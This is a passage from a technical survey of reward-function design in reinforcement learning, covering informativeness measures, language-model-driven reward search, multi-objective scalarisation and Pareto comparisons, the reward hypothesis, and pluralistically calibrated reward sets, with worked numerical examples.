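Agents learned more slowly from the goal reward alone than from either reward with a penalty for each step. They also learned more slowly with the constant subgoal reward of −0.7 than with no subgoals, but much faster with rising subgoal rewards than with constant ones. Giving every state its own reward was not enough for fast learning, since another such reward function, with an action gap near zero, did much worse.

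The action gap does not explain the difference between the first two rows. The goal is 59 steps away and the discount factor is 0.95, so a wasted step at the start reduces the discounted return by 0.95⁵⁹ × 0.05 = 0.0024 under the goal reward and by 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 under the step penalty. The second gap is exactly 20 times the first because the step penalty is the goal reward multiplied by 20 and then shaped with a constant potential. But multiplying all rewards by 20 does not change the choices of a Q-learning agent that starts with every estimate at zero, because it multiplies all the estimates by 20.

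The difference in learning speed comes from the shaping. Under the goal reward, all the estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Under the step penalty, actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, so it explores systematically, and the time grows at most with the square of the number of states.

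### Informativeness

Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measures how clearly a reward distinguishes right actions from wrong ones in the short term. For a wrong action a in state s, let G(s, a) be the return that the agent loses under the original reward by taking a once and then acting optimally. Let G_h(s, a) be the loss under the new reward, counting only the immediate reward and those of the next h steps. One version of the *informativeness* of the new reward is

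I = − Σ max(0, G(s, a) − G_h(s, a)),

summed over states, wrong actions and a chosen set of horizons h. The highest possible value is 0, which means that even a short-sighted agent can see the full cost of every mistake.

In the food example with h = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Taking the snack actually loses 7.1, but under the food-only reward it appears to gain 1, so it contributes −8.1. Turning back in the first corridor cell actually loses 1.71 but appears to lose nothing, so it contributes −1.71. Turning back in the second cell gives up an immediate reward of 10, so it contributes 0. The total is −9.81. The bonus reward scores −7.81, and the shaped reward scores 0.

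The bonus reward therefore scores better than the food-only reward, even though a far-sighted agent trained on it performs badly. To prevent this, Devidze also requires that every optimal policy under the new reward be optimal under the original one.

Devidze proves that shaping with the optimal values always achieves the maximum score, but this gives nearly every state its own reward, which makes the reward hard for people to read. Devidze's method therefore limits how many states may have a reward and chooses them one at a time, each time adding the state that raises informativeness the most. Calculating informativeness requires an optimal policy and its values under the original reward, so a designer who can calculate it has already solved the task. The method is mainly useful when a teacher knows the answer and a learner doesn't, as in educational games and training simulators.

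What helps a beginner may not help a more advanced learner. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a version that takes the learner's current policy π into account. In its simplest form, the score is the average, over the states and actions the learner visits, of

w(s) × π(a | s) × [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] × [R(s, a) − R̄(s)].

Here w(s) is how often an expert visits state s, and A(s, a) is the true advantage of action a over the expert's own choice. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the averages of A and R over the learner's actions in that state. The score is high when the new reward R favours actions that are better than the learner's usual ones. It comes from an approximation of how much one small training step on R would improve the learner's policy.

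If the learner in the food example takes the snack half the time, the fork contributes −0.89 to the food-only reward's score and 0.89 to the bonus reward's score. Once the learner enters the corridor 99% of the time, the fork contributes only 0.001 to the bonus reward's score, because the learner has little left to learn at the fork. These figures leave out the weights for how often the expert and the learner visit each state.

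Devidze and colleagues proved that if an expert keeps choosing the highest-scoring reward, the learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. The proof assumes a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so the expert can in effect tell it what to do.

Devidze and colleagues also tested the method with an ordinary policy gradient learner on two small navigation tasks. In one, the agent had to find a goal in a grid of four rooms. In the other, it had to pick up a key before going to the goal. In both, agents learned faster with rewards that adapted to their policy than with the original reward or with rewards chosen by Devidze's earlier measure. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different flawed policies, such as often choosing the wrong direction at doorways. Devidze and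 colleagues warn that rewards that keep changing could make learning unstable.

All of these measures need value functions or something equivalent:

| Measure | What the designer needs | Depends on the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Action gap | Values of all actions under the target policy | No |
| Subjective discount | Optimal policies for a range of discount factors | No |
| Informativeness | An optimal policy and its values under the original reward | No |
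| Adaptive informativeness | The values of an expert policy and the learner's current policy | Yes |

The measures in the table require values that a designer facing a large new task won't have, so they are mostly useful for understanding why some rewards are easier to learn from. The reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied in language models is much easier to measure, because it requires only the scores of the learner's own answers.

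### Automated reward search

Without a fast way to predict which reward will work, designers have to search. Singh and colleagues tried every candidate in a fixed set. Later researchers used genetic programming to evolve reward formulas, or adjusted a reward's parameters by following the gradient of the designer's objective. Language models made it practical to search among arbitrary programs. In one round on a button-pressing task, a system called Eureka had a language model write eight reward functions and trained a policy on each for a million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%.

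*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the October 2026 benchmark from the first section, reimplements 14 search methods and compares six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks. REvolve, which evolves several separate populations of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

The benchmark's developers also tested 30 individual design choices, and only four clearly helped:

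- keeping the version of each policy that scored highest on its own reward during training
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- using task success as the measure of fitness
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

They then tested 24 slightly modified versions of an existing method, RDA, on four tasks. The resulting method and a close variant took the top two places in the overall ranking.

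Much of the benefit of searching seems to come from trying many rewards, and less from feedback. On ten manipulation tasks with a budget of 80 rewards, writing all 80 at once without feedback worked about as well as spreading them over five rounds, with an average difference in success rate of about 0.01. But most of these tasks were easy. With a budget of 16, a single round gave the worst results on three of the harder tasks.

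Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, also found that results vary widely. Their average candidate failed, so they needed several runs to find a good one. Their system, LEARN-Opt, uses a language model to write both the rewards and the fitness measure from only a description of the task. It matched or beat Eureka, which needs a fitness measure from the designer. If the language model misunderstands the description, the same mistake may appear in both the reward and the fitness measure, and the search will then favour rewards that contain it.

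Screening candidate rewards before training could greatly reduce the amount of training a search needs, but there is little evidence yet on how much. CARD, which checks whether a new reward ranks earlier successes above failures, used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods in the benchmark. It performed worse, but by less than the difference in training would suggest. Most of the reduction in training comes from CARD generating only one reward per round instead of eight, and none of the 30 design choices in the benchmark was a screening step. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient could serve as a similar check using human rankings.

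Other systems make training itself more efficient. LaRes trains one agent for each reward but lets them all learn from the same recorded experience, recalculating the rewards for each agent. Cardenoso and Caarls also describe ORSO, which divides a limited amount of training among the candidates and gives more to those that look promising. These methods still judge a reward by the behaviour it produces, but they can drop a bad one sooner. However, they may also drop a reward whose agent learns slowly at first but would have ended up with a better policy.

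## How can reward functions be compared when there are several objectives?

The reward functions so far give each transition a single number. A designer with several objectives can keep them separate by using a *vector reward*, which gives each transition a list of numbers, one per objective. A policy has a separate expected return for each objective. Suppose a delivery robot has one reward for speed and another for safety. Policy X has an expected return of 3 on speed and 5 on safety, and policy Y has 4 on speed and 3 on safety.

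One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, so someone has to decide how much safety to give up for a gain in speed. The simplest rule is a *weighted sum*, which multiplies each return by a weight and adds the results. A weighted sum is one kind of *scalarisation*, which turns several objectives into a single number.

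### A change of units can reverse the choice

With equal weights, X scores 8 and Y scores 7. If the designer multiplies every speed reward by a factor above 2, Y scores higher than X. With a factor of 10, for example, Y scores 43 and X scores 35.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to ignore scale, so it can't detect this change if we compare the components one at a time. The new speed reward is at distance 0 from the old one and the safety reward is the same as before, but the two designs lead to different choices.

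The EPIC distance between the two sums does reveal the change. If the original speed and safety rewards are uncorrelated and have equal variance after canonicalisation, the distance between "speed plus safety" and "ten times speed plus safety" is 0.34.

Other scalarisation rules respond differently to a change of units. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, discuss all the rules in this table except equal weights:

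| Rule | Original units | Speed multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Y loses, 7 to 8 | Y wins, 43 to 35 |
| Safety first, speed only to break ties | X wins | X wins |
| Highest return on the worst objective | Tie, 3 to 3 | X wins, 5 to 3 |
| Highest speed with a safety return of at least 4 | X wins | X wins |
| Most targets met (3.5 for speed, 4 for safety) | Tie, 1 to 1 | X wins, 2 to 1 |

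*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) lists softer versions of the worst-objective rule, such as one that uses the lowest few rewards instead of only the lowest.

Potential shaping doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks policies, because a weighted sum of shaped rewards is a shaped version of the original sum. But it can change the ranking under the worst-objective rule. For example, shaping the safety reward with a potential of −1 in the starting state raises every policy's safety return by 1. In the original units, X and Y tied before this shaping, and Y beats X by 4 to 3 after it.

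### What a comparison must fix

If the designer knows the weights on the objectives, we can combine each vector reward into a single reward by taking a weighted sum. We can then apply any of the distances from earlier sections, and their guarantees still hold.

If the weights are unknown, the comparison must at least fix the relative scale of the objectives. The components can then be rescaled only if all are multiplied by the same number. In the original units, X is better than Y whenever speed has less than two thirds of the total weight. A designer who expects the weights to fall within some range could compute the distance between the two weighted sums across that range and report the largest value.

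A third option is to compare only the sets of Pareto-optimal policies. These sets don't depend on the units of the rewards, because dominance compares returns on one objective at a time. If every component of one vector reward is equivalent to the matching component of another, the two have the same Pareto-optimal policies. But two vector rewards can also share the same Pareto-optimal policies when their components are not equivalent. For example, if the safety reward is the negative of the speed reward, every policy is Pareto-optimal, whatever the speed reward is. The set can also be too large to compute. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the number of Pareto-optimal policies can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

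Trying every possible weighting doesn't always find the whole set either. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives an example with four actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.2) and (0.65, 0.3). No other action dominates the last one, but under every weighted sum, one of the first two scores higher. This problem disappears if the agent can choose actions at random. Choosing the first action 35% of the time and the second 65% of the time gives (0.675, 0.325) on average, which dominates (0.65, 0.3). This works in general because the visit frequencies of all policies, including random ones, form a polytope. The possible returns therefore form a convex set, and each Pareto-optimal point maximizes some weighted sum.

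### Using distances to find compromises

*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (Kim, Yoo and Woo, 2024) uses EPIC to find compromises between objectives. Its method, ParIRL, starts with recordings of two experts who favour different objectives, such as a fast driver and an economical one. It learns a reward from each expert, then learns new rewards with a target EPIC distance from both. One target is small, so each new reward is close to one of the previous two. Repeating the process gives a series of rewards and policies that range from one expert's priorities to the other's.

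Because EPIC ignores scale, the units of the two rewards don't matter. A reward halfway between two uncorrelated ones is at an EPIC distance of 0.38 from each, even if one of them is multiplied by 10. However, "halfway" depends on how much each reward varies over the coverage distribution, which may be unrelated to how much people value speed and safety.

Kim and colleagues also adapt EPIC's bound on regret. Apart from a term for coverage, the new bound is proportional to the average distance from the learned reward to the objectives' rewards, weighted by each objective's importance. This bound can't be used to identify the right compromise. Suppose speed and safety are equally important, uncorrelated and equally variable. The correct combined reward has an average distance of 0.38 from the two. A copy of the speed reward has distances of 0 and 0.71, which average 0.35, so the bound is lower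 for a reward that leaves out safety. The researchers found that training was often unstable when they penalised the weighted average directly, possibly for this reason, and that target distances worked better.

They judged the resulting policies by *hypervolume*, the area of all combinations of returns that at least one policy in the set matches or beats, measured from a reference point. For X and Y, measured from zero, the hypervolume is 18. ParIRL had a higher average hypervolume than the best competing method. The choice of distance mattered too:

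| Distance used in ParIRL | Running robot | Robot moving in two directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 3.37 | 2.28 |
| Pearson distance without canonicalisation | 4.02 | 4.96 |
| EPIC | 4.97 | 5.37 |

These figures come from only three runs per method, but they suggest that removing shaping helps in practice when a learning algorithm has to balance two rewards.

### Comparing the weights

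If two designers agree on the objectives but not on their importance, we can compare their weights directly. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (2025) measures the angle between weight vectors, which ignores their overall size. For example, the angle between equal weights and weights of 10 to 1 is 39 degrees. A learned set of weight vectors meets the paper's criterion if each vector is close to some acceptable one. This criterion detects wrong vectors but not missing ones, so a set with a single correct vector would pass.

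Very different weights can lead to the same choice among the available policies. X scores higher than Y whether the weight on speed is 0.1 or 0.6, with the rest on safety. But if a new policy Z earns 3.5 on speed and 4.5 on safety, Z scores highest with a weight of 0.6, while X still scores highest with 0.1. Good results with today's policies therefore don't show that the weights are right.

This matters in organ transplantation, where the possible outcomes change with the supply of donors and with medical practice. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people to compare hypothetical outcomes of the whole system, including ones that no current policy could achieve. The objectives included survival after transplant, deaths on the waiting list and fairness. Participants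 answered about 40 questions on average, and an algorithm used the answers to estimate a weight for each objective. Language-model prediction methods that also had the participants' written explanations were no more accurate than the weighted sums.

Zilberstein and colleagues then combined the participants' weights and searched for a better allocation policy. Under the combined weights, the current US policy achieved 66% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, and the new policy achieved 95%. Both percentages depend on the weights being right.

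A designer can also test the relative scale of two rewards before training. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents that search for information, with one reward for the quality of the answer and another for progress in finding evidence, each ranging from 0 to 1. The researchers tried several weights for the evidence reward on 3,840 saved trajectories and counted how often adding it reversed the order of two answers to the same question. They chose a weight of 0.25. At this weight, an answer with a quality of 1 always scores higher than one with a quality of 0, but an answer with a quality of 0.5 and full evidence scores higher than one with a quality of 0.6 and no evidence.

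Sometimes even the objectives' rewards are unknown. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) try to learn them from comparisons in which people may call two trajectories "incomparable". They assume people do so more often when the differences in reward between the trajectories vary widely across the objectives. Under this assumption, the answers reveal only the sum and spread of these differences.

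With three or more objectives, infinitely many vector rewards remain possible. For example, one trajectory might beat another by 3 on one objective and tie on the other two, or it might lose by 1 on that objective and win by 2 on each of the others. The sum is 3 and the spread is the same in both cases, so the model predicts the same answers, even though the first trajectory dominates only in the first case. With two objectives, the only ambiguities are which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. Drago and colleagues proved that the policy with the best equally weighted sum can be found with any number of objectives, given exact knowledge of how often people give each answer. Comparing learned vector rewards component by component makes little sense when the data can't determine the components.

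### Can a single reward express every goal?

A designer could try to avoid these problems by combining all the objectives into one reward. According to Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, this should be possible, because maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They considered preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and asked when a *Markov reward* can represent them. A Markov reward depends only on the current transition and not on what happened earlier, like every reward function in the previous sections. They proved that one exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

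- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
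- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which may depend on that step.

Someone who regards speed and safety as incomparable violates completeness, and someone who sets a limit on average risk violates independence. Suppose the robot must be as fast as possible with a safety return of at least 4. Policy X, which earns 3 on speed and 5 on safety, is then better than policy Y, which earns 4 and 3 and so breaks the limit. Now mix each with a cautious policy that earns 2 on speed and 6 on safety, using each half the time. The mixture with X earns 2.5 and 5.5, and the mixture with Y earns 3 and 4.5. Both satisfy the limit, so the mixture with Y is now better because it is faster. One can conclude either that limits on averages are irrational or that independence is too strict, and the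 theorem doesn't establish which is right.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. Suppose the notification app should send one message a day, either in the morning or in the evening. If its state contains only the time of day, no reward makes only these two policies optimal. If both are optimal, then notifying and staying silent are equally good at each time, so sending two messages or none is optimal too. Bowling and colleagues show that such tasks violate temporal indifference. The problem is solved if the state also includes the number of messages sent today, as it does for the app in the first section. A designer could then give 1 for the first message and −1 for the second. Abel and colleagues also provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment,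 or report that none exists.

Skalse and Abate proved that when a rule combines several objectives, a single Markov reward can reproduce its ranking of all policies only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum. Consider a rule that scores each policy by its worst objective. Policy P earns 4 on speed and 0 on safety, and policy Q earns 0 on speed and 4 on safety, so both score 0. A policy that behaves like each of them half the time earns 2 on both objectives and scores 2. But any single reward that values P and Q equally gives this mixture the same value, so it can't rank the mixture higher. A designer who uses a weighted sum could therefore get a policy that scores 0 instead of 2, because unequal weights select P or Q and equal weights make all three policies tie. Skalse and Abate leave open how large the loss can be in general.

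They found a similar limit for risk. Suppose an agent wants to maximise the expected square root of its total reward. It then prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, since √5 = 2.24 and half of √11 is 1.66. If it has already collected 100, it prefers the gamble, which gives an expected square root of 10.27 instead of 10.25. The right choice therefore depends on the reward collected so far, which a Markov reward can't take into account unless the state includes it.

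This helps settle part of another dispute. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk aversion, and that general methods based on one reward are preferable to specialised ones. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes this. Silver and colleagues are right about weighted combinations, but representing risk aversion with a single reward generally requires a richer state. For the other rules in the table, a designer may need an algorithm that keeps the objectives separate.

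These results are less restrictive if the designer cares only about the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate note that any deterministic policy based on the current state is optimal for some reward. But the designer may need to know the policy already to write that reward.

### Choosing a design by several criteria

Even when the task has a single objective, a designer may want a reward function to be faithful to the goal, easy to learn from, robust to changes in the environment and easy to read. We can treat these criteria as objectives and look for reward functions that no other candidate dominates.

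For example, at the fork in the previous section, a snack worth 1 is one step away in one direction and a meal worth 10 is three steps away in the other. The table compares the three rewards from that section, using an agent that looks two steps ahead. To test robustness, we remove the meal but leave the corridor open and the rewards unchanged.

| Reward | Ranks behaviours correctly | Fitness | Fitness without the meal | Different non-zero rewards |
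|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | Yes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bonus for entering the corridor | No | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Shaped | Yes | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The shaped reward dominates the bonus reward, so the designer can discard the bonus reward. Neither the shaped reward nor the food-only reward dominates the other. The food-only reward is easier to read and still works without the meal, while the shaped reward gets a short-sighted agent to the meal. The shaped reward remains faithful in the changed environment, where its optimal policy is to take the snack. But its potentials still make the snack look bad in the short term, so an agent would need to look about 20 steps ahead to choose it.

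Adding the criteria scores together would bring back the problem of units. Fitness here ranges up to 10 and an EPIC distance only up to 1, so fitness would dominate an unweighted sum. Keeping the criteria separate avoids this but may eliminate few candidates. If ten candidates have random, unrelated scores, on average about three are Pareto-optimal with two criteria and about seven with four.

A common alternative is to optimize one criterion and turn the others into requirements, as Devidze and Sowerby and their colleagues do in the previous section's methods. Running the linear program of Sowerby and colleagues with different subjective discounts would show the trade-off between the discount and the action gap. Nyanhongo and colleagues similarly suggest using reward distances to look for rewards that are easier to learn from among those with the same optimal policies as a sparse reward.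 The fork shows that such a search should also include tests in changed environments, because equivalence to the true reward doesn't guarantee that a limited agent will cope with them.

### When people disagree

Each person's preferences can also count as an objective. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B and the rest prefer B. A single reward must rank one above the other, so a chatbot trained on it will tend to ignore one of the groups. Averaging everyone's rewards requires a common scale, since otherwise a person whose rewards are ten times as large would have ten times the influence.

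In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose learning a small set of weighted reward functions instead. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of rewards that prefer one answer matches the share of people who do. The set's error is the average squared difference between these shares. In the example, a single reward has an error of at least 0.4² = 0.16, while two rewards with opposite rankings and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an error of 0. Developers can train a separate policy on each reward. They can then show users several answers, let users choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

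The set doesn't have to be large. If we choose k people at random and for each one use a reward that matches their preferences, the expected error is at most 1/(4k), so 25 rewards are enough to keep it to 0.01. In practice nobody knows these rewards, and Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt. They instead train reward models one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the earlier ones. In their experiments, the resulting sets had lower error than the best possible single reward.

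Perfect calibration still doesn't guarantee that the rewards represent real people. Suppose half of the population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. The population splits evenly on every pair. A set with one reward that ranks them A, C, B and another that ranks them B, C, A produces the same splits, but the second reward ranks B first, although nobody in the population does. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mixture of preferences can't be determined from comparisons without the annotators' identities. Asking some people to rank all three answers would distinguish these two cases.

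A calibrated set may also include extreme rewards that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues proved that removing the worst of these causes only a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is loose. Suppose the set starts with an error of 0.01 and the best available reward disagrees with a random person 10% of the time. If we remove the rewards that disagree more than 90% of the time, the error is only guaranteed to stay below 0.19, a bound higher than the 0.16 error of a single reward in the 60–40 example.
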